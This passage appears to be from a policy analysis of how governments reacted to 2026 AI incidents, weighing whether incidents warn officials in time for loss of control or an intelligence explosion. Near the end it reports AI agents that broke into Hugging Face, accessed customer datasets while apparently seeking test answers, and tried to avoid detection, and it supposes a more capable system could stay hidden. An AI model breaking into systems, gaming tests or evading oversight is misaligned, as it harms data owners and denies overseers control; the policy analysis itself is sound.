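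A few politicians have taken that step. Sanders and Casar cited the summer's hacking cases in support of their bill, but evidence about the pace of AI research seems to have prompted the later warnings. Burnham drew on the AI Security Institute's letter, and Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement just after METR published its estimate for Anthropic.

This makes sense, because a break-in is evidence of how an AI system behaves but little evidence of how fast research is moving. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research done by Claude may matter more in the long run than what happened at Hugging Face, but it did not damage any computers, and there are no reports of officials holding emergency calls about it.

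### Whether incidents wake governments up in time

The year can be read hopefully, because officials did not need a disaster to make them pay attention. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an administration that first gave companies a relatively free hand and then took a more cautious stance in June. The change began with Mythos, before the summer's break-ins. Each incident since then has brought in more people, including state attorneys general and heads of government. Paul Christiano predicted in 2013 that governments would grow more concerned as the technology approached, and so far he appears to be right.

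On a less hopeful reading, governments keep preparing for the previous incident. After a model turned out to be good at hacking, the White House set up voluntary hacking tests. The tests applied just before release, so they did not cover the internal experiment that went wrong in July. Companies then promised better internal controls, and officials, embarrassed by late reports, demanded faster notification. These measures are sensible, but a government would not learn from any of them that AI had taken over most of a company's research. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

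Both readings are partly right. Awareness of loss of control has grown quickly, but the second reading better describes what the federal government has done about it. The Kill Switch Act would be an exception, because it is binding and not limited to hacking. Even so, officials could use it only after a model had done something dangerous, and an intelligence explosion might be well advanced by then.

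Governments also had time to learn between events. The July attack began about 93 days after the bankers' meeting on Mythos, and Trump signed the White House order 56 days after the meeting. If AI had progressed ten times as fast, the same advance would have taken about nine days, and by the time the order was signed, AI would have advanced six times as far as it actually did between the two events. Officials might work faster in such an emergency, and incidents do not arrive in strict proportion to progress. But even if AI had progressed only twice as fast, the July attack would have come after about 46 days, before the order was ready.

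The harm was also limited for reasons that may not last. The agents that broke into Hugging Face accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for test answers, and they did not hide well enough to escape detection. A more capable system with a reason to stay hidden might go undetected. Officials are also learning from a selective sample, because most governments know only what the public knows. If Bonta's figures are right, the public had heard of only about a third of OpenAI's incidents.
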